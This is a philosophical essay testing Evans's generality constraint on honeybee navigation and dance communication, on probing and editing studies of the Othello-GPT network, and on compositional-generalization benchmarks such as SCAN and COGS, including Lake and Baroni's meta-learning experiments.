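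Some of the other evidence is also weaker than it looks. At the easternmost site, 94 per cent of the bees came closer to the real food than to the place where the danced flight would have taken them, but the food and the hive both lay to the west. A bee that drifted homewards while searching would have come closer to the food without knowing it was there. Homeward drift is less likely to explain the behaviour of the bees released at a site west of the food. Those bees made runs towards the food about as often as the bees released at the hive.

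Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, tested whether recruits also expect to see what the dancer saw. The dancers had flown north along a gravel road. The researchers released some recruits at the hive, some on a similar road, and some at the edge of a grass field only 185 metres from that road. All 21 bees released at the hive began with a straight flight as the dance indicated, compared with 19 of the 24 released on the similar road and 12 of the 21 released by the field. The difference between the road and field groups was not statistically significant, but their later searches differed clearly. The bees on the road searched along it, while those by the field mostly stayed near where they started.

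Bees from a distant hive didn't follow that road when they were released on it. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that bees have no general habit of following roads. The comparison is imperfect because those bees were in unfamiliar territory and didn't attempt the flight indicated by the dance.

Both teams think the bees have a map. Menzel (2023), who worked on both experiments, suggests in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* that this map is a network of remembered aerial views. Many biologists doubt that insects have maps, an idea that Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) call "highly contentious" in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*. They found that bumblebees can store several directions and distances at once and recall them at a familiar spot, which might be enough for shortcuts. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* likewise allows that bees in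 earlier experiments may just have been adding vectors. Suppose the recruit in the table recognises a tree at her release point and remembers that home is 600 metres to the west. If she adds the danced flight to that memory, she gets −600 + 333 = −267 metres east and 192 metres north, the same course a map would give her.

Biologists have good reason to care which of these a bee does, but it matters less for Evans's constraint, because either way she combines a location she learned from a dance with something she learned on a different flight.

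### Whether bees recombine enough

Carruthers thinks this is enough for beliefs. Bees dance for food, water, resin and nest sites. If a bee could distinguish only 36 directions and 50 distances, she could still represent 36 × 50 = 1,800 places. With four kinds of thing to find at each place, she could represent 7,200 states of affairs. A single dance is enough to make her represent a new one, so she can't have learned each separately. She also uses the same information to fly out, to return and to dance. Carruthers finds it wildly implausible that she has a separate system for each kind of behaviour, since every system would have to repeat the same demanding calculations.

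He also argues that bees have something like desires. Foragers are less likely to dance for weak sugar solutions, for the more distant of two equally good sites, or when a storm is coming. So a bee's actions depend on more than what she takes to be out there.

A bee still falls well short of Evans's constraint. She represents her hive and responds to sweetness, but nobody believes she can think that the hive is sweet. Carruthers replies that the strict constraint is too demanding. He argues that adults can combine almost any two concepts because they can *suppose* things, an ability that first appears when a toddler pretends that a banana is a telephone. Supposing is useful only to a creature that already has beliefs and makes plans, so it must have evolved in creatures that could already think, and it can't be what makes thinking possible.

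In *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)* (2009), he argues that every well-motivated version of the constraint supports the view that invertebrates have concepts. His own version requires only that a creature which can think that *a* is *F* can also think that *b* is *F*, for some other *b*, and that *a* is *G*, for some other *G*. Even this version excludes a creature with only one thought, because each thought must share its subject with another thought and its predicate with another. The smallest mind that meets this requirement has two subjects, two predicates and all four combinations.

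That minimum is a problem for Carruthers because Lormand's insect-like creature, which has four thoughts about warm and cold food and water, passes the weak version even if a separate innate unit carries each thought. Carruthers can answer that he offered the weak version as a requirement, not as proof of structure, and that 7,200 innate units would be much harder to believe in than four. But a bearing and a distance could combine like the two numbers in a map reference, and it isn't obvious that such a number is a concept.

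Aguilera Dreyse's *Do honeybees have concepts?* (2011) argues that bees fail the constraint and that Carruthers also has trouble saying which concepts they have. A bee's state could mean that there is nectar over there, or sugar, or something worth collecting, and her behaviour may not settle which. Calvo Garzón's *On the Cognitive Architecture of Insects and Other Information-Processing Systems* objects that by Carruthers's reasoning plants would have minds too. This is a problem for Carruthers only if plants can do something comparable, such as combining a direction learned on one occasion with a distance learned on another.

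A more awkward criticism concerns Carruthers's view of people. He thinks the human mind consists largely of specialised systems, or modules, but *Concepts and the Modularity of Thought* (2010) argues that no such mind could recombine its concepts freely. If so, his explanation of why people satisfy the strict constraint is in doubt, though his account of bees could still be right.

### Thinking about what isn't there

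Elisabeth Camp, in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009), agrees that a creature needn't be able to combine everything with everything. But she thinks a creature with concepts must also be able to use them when nothing in front of it prompts it to. A chimpanzee that fetches a stick to get termites out of a distant mound has to think about the stick and the mound when it can see at most one of them. On her view, the more freely a creature can call up and combine its representations, the more fully it has concepts. Bees can represent many locations, but they mostly do so when they have just found food or followed a dance, so they would rank fairly low on this scale.

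This seems to underrate the recruit, who follows a dance in the dark about a place she can't see and may never have visited. If the dance counts as the prompt, as Camp could say, then much of what people think when others talk to them is prompted too. Foragers that have fed at a feeder at a certain hour also return to it at that hour the next day, and the only obvious prompt is an internal clock.

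It is also unclear why being able to think without a prompt should matter to having a concept. A man who could think about spiders only when he saw a cobweb would have an odd lack of control over his thoughts, but when he saw one, he would think about spiders just as anyone else does. Camp's best answer is probably that he can have many other thoughts without a prompt, and that we would be less sure he had concepts if all his thoughts were like this one. That answer fits the view that having concepts is a matter of degree, but it leaves no definite point at which a creature starts to have them.

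### Forty pecks and fifty

In *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (2012), Jacob Beck keeps Evans's constraint as a test for concepts and argues that some representations fail it. His examples are analog magnitude states, in which something in the brain grows with the amount it represents, as the mercury in a thermometer rises with the temperature. An animal that relies on these states can tell two amounts apart only if the ratio between the amounts is large enough.

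Suppose a pigeon can tell which of two runs of pecks is longer only if one is at least a fifth longer than the other. It can represent that 40 pecks are fewer than 50, which is a quarter more, and that 38 are fewer than 47, which is nearly a quarter more. But it can't represent that 38 are fewer than 40, which is only about 5 per cent more. The pigeon seems to have representations of 38, 40 and the relation *fewer than*, yet it can't combine the three. If these representations were concepts, the pigeon would violate the constraint, so Beck concludes that they represent amounts without being concepts.

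Beck's critics can deny that the pigeon ever had separate representations of 38 and 40. Perhaps it has only a blurred representation of roughly that many pecks, which it uses for both. In that case it isn't failing to combine two representations, and it might satisfy the constraint with fewer, vaguer concepts. Beck could reply that the signal in the pigeon's brain is on average slightly stronger after 40 pecks than after 38. But if a state has to guide behaviour to represent anything, a difference that the pigeon can't use is weak evidence of two representations.

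A bee's sense of location is also imprecise. In *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour* (2025), Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues sent bees down a two-metre tunnel that in most trials pointed up to 45° away from the food, and filmed which way they turned when they came out. On average they turned towards the food, but individual bees varied widely, and some recruits were more than 90° off. This imprecision doesn't seem to come from the dancers' own navigation. Bees tracked by drone kept to their own routes within centimetres, according to *Honey Bees Follow Personal Flight Routes With Incredible Precision, Study Finds* (Open Magazine, June 2026). Recruits also search more precisely than the scatter of the dances predicts, which *Encoding and decoding of the information in the honeybee waggle dance* (2025) attributes to averaging over several waggle runs and to memory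 of the landscape.

So a recruit might act on a dance for either of two feeders 5° apart but be unable to represent that one is to the left of the other. On Beck's argument, she would then fail the constraint as the pigeon does, and his critics could give the same reply.

### Caesar and the prime numbers

Even people may not satisfy the strict constraint. Ann has the concept of a prime number and can think about Caesar, so the constraint requires that she be able to think that Caesar is a prime number. Evans avoided this result by exempting predicates of the wrong category for their subject. Camp argues in *The Generality Constraint and Categorial Restrictions* (2004) that people don't need the exemption. Ann understands both parts of the thought and how they fit together. She can see that Caesar is not a prime number, and what would follow if he were, such as that something divisible only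 by itself and one crossed the Rubicon. On this view, she can think the thought even though it is absurd, just as she can think that Tuesday loves the square root of two.

Someone could object that Ann is only following the rules for the words. If you tell her that Caesar is a *frumious* number, she can infer that he is a number without knowing what you mean. But Ann does know what it takes to be prime, and that is how she can tell that Caesar isn't. So Camp seems right about people, although this doesn't help Evans much with bees. If Carruthers is correct, Ann can entertain the thought about Caesar because she can suppose things for no practical reason, and a creature could lack that ability and still have beliefs.

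Imogen Dickie, in *The Generality of Particular Thought* (2010), criticises two arguments for the strong constraint and defends a weaker one. She thinks that someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* has other properties, for some *reasonable range* of properties, and that other things are *F*, for some reasonable range of things. Two abilities can combine widely but not without limit. For example, a pianist who can play with each hand may be unable to play certain pairs of parts together.

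One argument for the weaker requirement starts from what it takes to think about a particular thing. Suppose Ann is thinking about one of several cups on a table. She needs some way to keep her thoughts on that cup and not its neighbour, such as watching it as someone moves it around. Anyone who can follow a cup in this way will usually notice its shape, colour and location, so she will be able to think more about it than that it is hot. The argument does not show that she can think that the cup is insolvent. It works best for things that a thinker can perceive. The vagueness of "reasonable" is appropriate in a requirement based on tracking, since some things are easier to track than others.

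The recruit has never tracked the place where the food is, because she has only its bearing and distance. If she knew nothing else about the place, she would find it hard to meet Dickie's version. But if the result of the gravel-road experiment is right, following the dance also leads her to expect certain terrain on the way. She could then represent the place as having food and as lying along the road, which is a small range of properties but more than one.

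### Thought about a narrow subject

Evans was right that we have no reason to find parts in a thought if nothing in it ever appears anywhere else, but this supports a much weaker requirement than his constraint. The recruit uses her knowledge of a place in a new flight, in setting a course from an unexpected starting point and, once she has found the food, in her own dance. These uses are evidence that her representation has parts, even though she can't think that the hive is sweet. So representation without full generality is possible. Beck would accept this, because he denies that the pigeon's states are concepts but not that they represent amounts.

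Whether to call such states thoughts depends partly on what we want the word for. Carruthers describes an Australian digger wasp that builds a tower over her nest. Her perceptions guide each stage of the work and stop it at the right moment, but if an experimenter buries the tower in sand, making it useless, she doesn't adjust. Her perceptions seem to guide this one routine and nothing else. Davidson would deny thoughts to both the wasp and the bee because they can't talk, as he did to the dog barking up the wrong tree. But the bee is much more like a thinker than the wasp is, since she can acquire a false representation from another bee, connect it with her own memories, and act on it or not.

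It therefore seems reasonable to call her states thoughts, though they concern only a few kinds of thing and where to find them. Evidence that bees have separate systems for dancing and flying, each with its own record of where the food is, could change this. The location would then not be a shared part, and a recruit's state would look more like the wasp's.

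## A network trained only on the game of Othello

Othello-GPT is a small neural network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers can directly change one detail of what it represents. Biologists can't do this with a bee, though they can mislead her about where food is. If the network represents anything, it represents something about Othello, so it is a good system to study for thoughts that combine freely but only within a narrow subject.

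Othello has an eight-by-eight board. Four discs, two black and two white, start in the middle, and black moves first. A player must place a disc so that one or more enemy discs lie in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs, and the enemy discs in between then change colour. A player who can't do this misses a turn. One move can therefore change several squares, and a list of moves doesn't record which ones.

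In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves. It received each move as one of 60 arbitrary symbols, one for every square except the middle four, and nothing in the symbols indicated that C4 is next to B4. It never received a board, the rules or the result of a game. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. To check that it hadn't merely memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened at C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on games it had not seen was still 0.02 per cent.

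### Reading the board from the activations

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes, which only weight the activations and add them up, misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. Nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of processing, misclassified only 1.7 per cent at the network's best layer, compared with about 26 per cent when the network was untrained.

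A nonlinear probe is a small network, so the probe, not Othello-GPT, may have worked out the board. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises this worry. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed it by changing the labels. Instead of black and white, they used "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the other player's discs. Linear probes then classified up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 75 per cent for black and white.

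A probe could still do fairly well without tracking flips, because many discs keep the colour they started with. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the linear probe with a baseline that ignores every flip. The probe closes 92 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, so the activations must encode the results of flips as well as which squares are occupied.

"Mine" here means roughly that a disc belongs to whoever moves next. It can't mean what it means to a player, because the network has no side in the game. A disc that nobody touches changes from "mine" to "yours" when the turn passes, much as the day we call "tomorrow" becomes "today". Li and colleagues had looked for the colours a human spectator would notice, and Nanda and colleagues present this as a warning about projecting our preconceptions onto a network.

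### Changing one square

To count as representing the board, the network must also use the encoded board. Li and colleagues gave the network part of a game, then adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed, say from white to black at E6. Different moves are legal on the altered board, so if the network uses the encoded board, its predictions should change to match, even though it received the same list of moves.

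They scored each case by counting the illegal moves the network predicted and the legal moves it missed. Nanda and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler edit, in which they added a fixed pattern for the desired state to the activations. They also tested erasing discs. The table gives the average number of errors per case in each set of 1,000.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
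|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: boards that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues: boards that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues: changing a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues: erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The second row matters most for Evans's constraint. Every new disc in Othello must touch one that is already there, so no legal game can produce a lone disc in a corner surrounded by empty squares. The network's training contained no board like that and no list of moves leading to one. Yet its predictions fitted impossible boards at least as well as possible ones. They should have fitted impossible boards worse if the network stored boards whole or relied on familiar clusters of squares. So the part of the network that predicts moves seems to respond to what each square holds, even when the squares form a combination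 that never occurs.

The test was less severe than it may sound. Each altered board differed from a real position in only one square, so even the impossible boards were close to possible ones. The scoring also took as many of the network's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board, so the network didn't have to get the number right. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited several squares at once and still found almost no errors, but they excluded boards with disconnected groups of discs. A board with discs scattered at random would be a harder test than either.

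### How many boards, and how many parts

*MetaOthello* (2026) defines a board as 64 squares, each of which is white, black or empty. This gives 64 × 3 = 192 simple contents, such as that E6 is empty, and 3⁶⁴, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰, complete boards. The middle four squares are never empty, which reduces the count to 3⁶⁰ × 2⁴, or about 6.8 × 10²⁹, and a great many of those boards can't be reached in any game. The 20 million training games had at most 60 moves each, so they contained at most 1.2 billion positions. The network can't have a separate stored state for each board, unlike Lormand's insect, which could have a separate unit for each of its four thoughts.

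The network could, however, have a separate pattern for each of the 192 simple contents. It could then represent any board by adding up 64 of those patterns, one for each square. But the patterns for "E6 is mine" and "B2 is mine" might have nothing in common except the researchers' label, in which case the network would have no concept MINE that it used for both squares. Its simplest thoughts would have no parts, even though its representations of boards would. Ordinary linear probes can't show whether the network has such a concept, because researchers fit a separate probe to each square.

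Lee and colleagues looked for shared parts using Smolensky's method of multiplying fillers by roles. Their probe learns one pattern for each square and one for each of the three states, then combines them to decode the board. It reached 99 per cent accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the separate linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to about the same size with a general-purpose method reduced their accuracy to 85 per cent. The patterns for squares also reflected the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of the squares with the most similar patterns were neighbours, far more than when they replaced the network's activations with random codes.

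This is some evidence that the network's code has one part for the square and another for its state. It is weaker than the evidence from editing squares, since a probe can find structure in the code that the network doesn't use. Lee and colleagues say they don't claim that the network builds its boards by multiplication.

The middle squares allow a further test. No game leaves D4 empty, so an ordinary probe has no examples of "D4 is empty" to learn from. But if the code has shared parts, combining the pattern for D4 with the pattern for "empty" should produce a pattern for "D4 is empty". Researchers could add this pattern to the activations and check whether the network stops predicting moves that need an unbroken line of discs through D4. If it did, that would mean the network could represent something absent from its training by using parts it had learned elsewhere. A failure would be harder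 to interpret, because the middle squares are already outliers in Lee and colleagues' analysis.

### Local rules or one board

Even if the network represents the board, it may not compute the board's state by a general rule. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post, Jennifer Lin and colleagues report evidence that the network uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. An invented example is that if a player has just moved at A4, B4 holds an opponent's disc and C4 holds the player's own, then the disc on B4 flips. They couldn't exclude a single compact procedure running alongside such rules, but their best guess was that there isn't one.

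If they are right, the network could have the rule for one corner of the board without the matching rule for another, just as a lookup table can lack a line. Its ability to handle every square would then come from the amount of training it had, without being guaranteed by its design. Fodor and Pylyshyn said connectionists couldn't explain this kind of regularity, although the network displays it almost perfectly.

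A commenter on the post replied that a collection of local rules may be close to the best this kind of network can do. That seems plausible. A programmer would update the board after each move, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers and can't loop through a game of up to 60 moves. This explains why the rules are local, but it doesn't make them any more general. A better answer is that rules that compute squares separately can still write their results in a common code. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes individual neurons by conditions on the board, but still treats the network as first updating a board and then using it to predict moves.

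Nanda and colleagues found that from about the thirtieth move, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Late in a game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough to find them. But editing the network's internal board in the second half of games reduced errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network was still using it. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that language models commonly combine crude heuristics with more unified mechanisms. If so, it may be a mistake to ask whether the network has a board or a bag of rules, since it may have both.

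In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested for a unified board without looking inside the network. Two lists of moves that lead to the same position have the same legal continuations, so they checked whether the network's predictions reflected this. The network trained on random games passed for 98 per cent of positions. Another network, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 112,000 championship games, passed for almost none. When Vafa and colleagues replaced about one in ten of each network's moves with other legal moves, the championship network completed 5 per cent of games without an error, compared with 97 per cent for the network trained on random games. Yet the championship network's top prediction is usually legal, and nonlinear probes can read about 90 per cent of the squares from its activations. Being able to read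 the board from a network's activations is therefore poor evidence that the network treats a position the same way regardless of which moves led to it.

A second study is less favourable to networks trained on random games. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained new networks on Othello, then gave them a little further training on an arbitrary task in which each board had a label of 0 or 1. A network that thinks in boards should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and should usually give different answers for different boards. On a scale from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, the network of Othello-GPT's type scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for separating different ones. An untrained network scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello gave the trained network no advantage. The trained network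 was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. In a related experiment, networks often reconstructed a board that was wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the correct one.

These results show how easily a network learns something *new* in terms of the board, and a network could rely on the board to predict moves without using it to learn arbitrary labels. The label test also used only ten-move openings. In the same study, prior training on Othello raised accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent when the new task was a natural question about the board, namely which colour had more discs. So the network seems to have a board available, but perhaps in a form that blurs distinctions that make no difference to the next move. A theory on which content depends on use would predict some such blurring.

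### What lies outside the network's subject

Othello-GPT has several related capacities. Nanda and colleagues could also read from the network which discs had just been flipped, and when they removed this signal for one disc, the network's predictions mostly changed to match. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) gave the network illegal moves and found that probes could distinguish three kinds: playing on an occupied square, capturing nothing, and playing out of turn. They didn't test whether the network uses those distinctions.

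The network trained on random games seems to lack the concept of winning. The player with more discs at the end wins, and a probe could probably tell who is ahead by adding up the squares, but that would show only that the network contains the information. The network has no use for it, because players who choose legal moves at random choose the same way whether they are twenty discs ahead or behind. To test this, researchers could look for a pattern in the network that represents "ahead", change it without altering how any square is represented, and see whether the predictions change. They shouldn't change for this network, but they might for the one trained on championship games, whose predictions depend on many squares that don't affect which moves are legal.

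A feature's strategic label doesn't establish that the network uses it for strategy. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) reports features for "tile stability" in a network trained on Othello. Human players value stable discs because nobody can recapture them, but a network that only tracks the board could use the same feature to identify squares that no longer need updating.

The network distinguishes two sides. *How High Is 0.6?* found that it predicts a legal move 98.67 per cent of the time even after a player misses a turn, which the list of moves doesn't mark. But an opponent is someone who is trying to beat you, and neither side in the training games was trying to do anything. Researchers could train a copy on games between a strong player and a weak one, and see whether it learned to predict better moves for one side. A test for GAME is harder to think of, because the network has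 received only Othello and has had nothing to contrast a game with.

A molecularist could say that without WINNING or OPPONENT, the network's states are only about a grid of cells with three possible values, not about Othello. An externalist can't easily answer by appealing to real discs, because a program generated the training games without any. But its programmers meant it to play Othello, which may be enough to make the network's states about Othello. On either reading, the network can represent any square as mine or yours, and any square except the middle four as empty, including in combinations it has never encountered.

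So a system's capacities can come together within one subject without extending beyond it. Evans's constraint applies only to concepts a thinker already has. A bee responds to both her hive and sweetness but can't think that her hive is sweet, whereas Othello-GPT apparently has no concept of winning to combine with anything. A network that represents nothing beyond 64 squares may therefore come closer to satisfying the constraint than a bee does.

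## Networks taught to combine made-up words

Li and colleagues removed all games that opened at C5 from the training data of one copy of Othello-GPT, so those games were certainly new to it. Nobody can be as sure that an unusual sentence is new to a language model trained on much of the internet. If the model handles the sentence well, it may have put the meaning together from familiar parts, or its training data may have included thousands of similar sentences. Millière and Buckner explain that researchers avoid this problem by using small artificial datasets. The researchers leave certain combinations out of the training data but keep all the parts, then test the network on the omitted combinations.

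### Three levels of difficulty

How much a network's success proves depends on what the researchers left out of its training data. In 1994 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity. Vegner and colleagues use these levels to grade modern tests, and the first example below is theirs. The second is invented to fit Hadley's definition, and the third comes from *COGS*, a dataset by Kim and Linzen (2020).

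| Level | In the training data | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | John loves Mary. Jim loves John. Mary loves Jim. | Mary loves John. |
| Quasi | Mary loves Jim. John knows that Jim loves Mary. | John knows that Mary loves Jim. |
| Strong | A hedgehog ate the cake. | A girl said that Emma called the hedgehog. |

At the weak level, the sentence is new, but every word is in a position it occupied in training. For example, "Mary" has already appeared as a subject and "John" as an object. The quasi level adds sentences inside sentences. "Mary" has never been the subject of a clause after "knows that", but it has been the subject of a simple sentence, and the training data included other clauses of that shape. Strong systematicity requires the network to handle a word in a position it never occupied anywhere in training, such as "hedgehog" as an object when it has appeared only as a subject.

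By this standard, Fodor and Pylyshyn's example can be harder than it looks. To understand "Mary loves John", someone who has heard only one thing about the couple, that John loves Mary, must interpret each name in a new position. People do this easily, and Kim and Linzen cite evidence that children under two can already do it with nouns. They also report that Hadley found none of the networks he reviewed in 1994 to be as systematic as people.

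### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017) returned to the question in *Generalization without Systematicity*, with the kind of network then used for machine translation. They created SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words with a simple grammar. The network has to turn each command into a sequence drawn from six possible actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times.

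Lake and Baroni tried 180 network designs on several ways of dividing the commands into training and test sets. The table gives the accuracy of the best design for each division.

| Division | Training | Test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.8% |
| Length | Commands needing up to 22 actions | Commands needing 24 to 48 | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
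| "Jump" | "Jump" by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

The random division is easy, and Vegner and colleagues suspect that it tests only the weak level. One network scored about 93 per cent after training on just 4 per cent of the commands, but even that small sample contains most of the shorter phrases that make up the longer commands.

The "jump" division matters most for systematicity. The network had learned to carry out the command "jump", and it could "run twice" and "walk twice", but it could not "jump twice". Fodor and Pylyshyn said that minds with gaps like this never occur, but this network had one, at least for jumping. Lake and Baroni found that the network's internal state for "run" was similar to its states for "look" and "walk", while its state for "jump" was not much like any of them. The network therefore had no basis for treating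 jumping as the same sort of thing as running.

The figure for "turn left" is also less impressive than it looks, because turning left is part of many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had plenty of practice at producing that action in combination. It also made very odd mistakes. One network could "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". If a person made that mistake, we would wonder what she thought "twice" meant.

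When the training data included 8 longer "jump" commands, accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3 per cent, and with 32 it reached 88.4 per cent. A person needs to hear a new verb only once to use it in longer commands.

These results are from 2017, and researchers have since found several ways to solve the "jump" division. That doesn't necessarily mean they have built systematic networks. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), which Baroni co-wrote, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization, and Vegner and colleagues report that simple modelling tricks are enough to do well on it.

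### New words and new structures

SCAN's commands cover very little of English. COGS covers more, with sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake", which the network must translate into a logical notation. Kim and Linzen trained networks on 24,155 examples and tested them on 21 kinds of cases missing from the training data.

Most of these gaps involve a known structure with a new word in it, like the hedgehog as an object. In the others, the structure is new. For example, the training data contains "Noah ate the cake on the plate", but phrases like "on the plate" only describe objects. The test includes "The cake on the plate burned", where the phrase describes the subject. Other tests contain longer chains of phrases than any training sentence, as in "the ball in the bottle on the table on the floor".

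The networks scored 96 to 99 per cent on new sentences of familiar kinds, but averaged only 16 to 35 per cent, depending on their design, on sentences that tested the gaps in their training. Nearly all of their correct answers on those sentences came from putting words into known structures, and accuracy on new structures was at or near zero. The networks failed even on three to five layers of nesting, which people can follow.

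The networks may have had less than half of what recombination requires. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) points out that the word tests in COGS amount to filling in fixed templates. A network could pass them with a stock of complete sentence patterns and a list of words that fit the gaps. This is more than the learner with the phrase book had, but it isn't a general rule for building sentences.

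The scores of zero may be misleading too. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) traced some of the failures to COGS's notation, which numbers each thing in a sentence by the position of its word, counting from zero. The cake is number 3 in "Noah ate the cake on the plate" and number 1 in "The cake on the plate burned". In the training sentences, only objects had phrases like "on the plate" attached, so nothing with such a phrase was ever number 1. A network that understood the second sentence might still have trouble writing the answer, and COGS counts an answer as wrong if a single symbol is out of place.

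Wu and colleagues rewrote the notation without changing its meaning. Each number came with a redundant "x" and an underscore, and deleting these raised one kind of network's score from 62.4 to 81.1 per cent on a test of names that had appeared in training only in isolation. The deletion did little to improve performance on new structures, but other changes that preserved the meaning allowed even basic networks to make progress on them.

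A notation can also make a task too easy. In one popular rewriting of COGS, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes "a zebra needs a zebra to walk", which would also be true if one zebra needed a different one to walk. Models score much better with this notation, but partly because they don't have to show that both mentions refer to the same zebra. Wu and colleagues' own version keeps this information, and it was still very hard for the networks they tested. So the notation explains some of the failures, but probably not all of them.

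### Practice at learning languages

Training a network on a single language gives it little reason to treat words as interchangeable parts. If "dax" always means red, it can store that fact anywhere. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, changed the training so that words kept changing their meanings. They call the method meta-learning for compositionality, and it works like this:

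1. A program invents a small language. Four content words each stand for a coloured disc, and three function words each stand for a rule, such as repeating a disc or swapping two groups of discs.
2. The program writes some example phrases in this language, together with the discs they mean, and a new phrase as a query.
3. It joins the query and all the examples into one long input.
4. The network produces a row of discs as its answer, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to bring the answer closer to the right one.
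5. The program then moves on to another language, in which "dax" might be blue or might mean "repeat".

After training the network on 100,000 such languages, Lake and Baroni freeze its weights and test it on a new one. One content word appears only by itself in the examples, as "jump" did in SCAN, and the queries combine it with the function words.

The test language has the three rules below, though the words and colours varied. Suppose the examples include these:

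| Phrase | Discs |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green |

"Fep" repeats the disc before it three times. "Blicket" puts the disc before it on both sides of the disc after it. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it. The last example shows that "kiki" is applied after the other rules. "Zup" appears only by itself.

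In the query "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", the part before "kiki" gives red yellow red, and the part after it gives yellow yellow yellow. "Kiki" swaps them, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. None of the examples combines "zup" with anything, so copying a similar phrase won't produce the answer.

A version of this method also worked on the older tests. On SCAN's "jump" division, the error rate fell from 99.27 per cent with ordinary training to 0.22 per cent. On the COGS tests with new words in known structures, it fell from 6.08 to 0.87 per cent. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of the verbs during training, so that "jump" might mean walk in one round and look in the next. Training therefore included phrases like "jump twice", though "jump" had no settled meaning there, and by Hadley's standard the word was no longer in a new position at the test. The network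 still had to work out the word's meaning from one example and use it in a familiar pattern, which is well beyond what the 2017 networks could do. The method did not help with SCAN's longer commands or the new structures in COGS, where the error rate was 100 per cent.

### Twenty-five people and a network

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of language to 25 people, who studied 14 examples and answered 10 queries. The people got 80.7 per cent of the answers exactly right, and 72.5 per cent when the answer was longer than any in the examples. When Lake and Baroni sampled from the network's possible answers, as though it were a group of people, it scored 82.4 per cent overall and 77.8 per cent on the longer answers. When they took its most probable answer instead, the best run was right every time.

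People's mistakes followed patterns. Some came from giving each word one disc, as if "fep" were a colour too. Others came from keeping the discs in the same order as the words when "kiki" should have swapped them. The network made both kinds of mistake, but giving each word one disc accounted for 56.3 per cent of its errors, compared with 24.4 per cent of people's.

The match in overall accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because when training this version of the network, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer in about 20 per cent of cases with one that followed the human patterns of error. They chose that proportion because people had been right about 80 per cent of the time. So the network learned to be wrong about as often as people are, and in similar ways. The comparison shows that one ordinary network can both combine words by rule and make human-looking mistakes, which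 earlier networks had not done, but not that the network gets its answers the way people do. The people had about 23 minutes with one language, while the network had trained on 100,000 languages.

### Changing the language slightly

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a different version of Lake and Baroni's network, which was the most systematic available because it was trained only on correct answers. They first kept the original test language and changed only the queries, generating 100 at random and trying each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

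One of the failures has the same form as the query worked out above, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The network got it right for 46 per cent of the assignments. The figure rises to 70 per cent if we also accept answers that apply "blicket" to everything after it, a grouping the test language doesn't allow. Lake suggested shuffling the examples in case their original order had confused the network. With the examples shuffled, the two figures were 64 and 86 per cent.

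Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the network succeeded on a very similar query, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". They compare this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is a little unfair, because the correct answer to the easier query is six yellow discs, so the network could have put the parts in the wrong order and still answered correctly. But its failure on the harder query still counts against it, because that query uses only rules and phrase lengths that were common in training.

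The network's accuracy also depended on which colour the held-out word meant, although the rules treat all colours alike. With the examples in their original order, the network was right 62 per cent of the time when the word meant green and 16 per cent of the time when it meant yellow. If a child could use a new word when it meant green but usually not when it meant yellow, we would suspect that she had learned something about green things rather than the rule.

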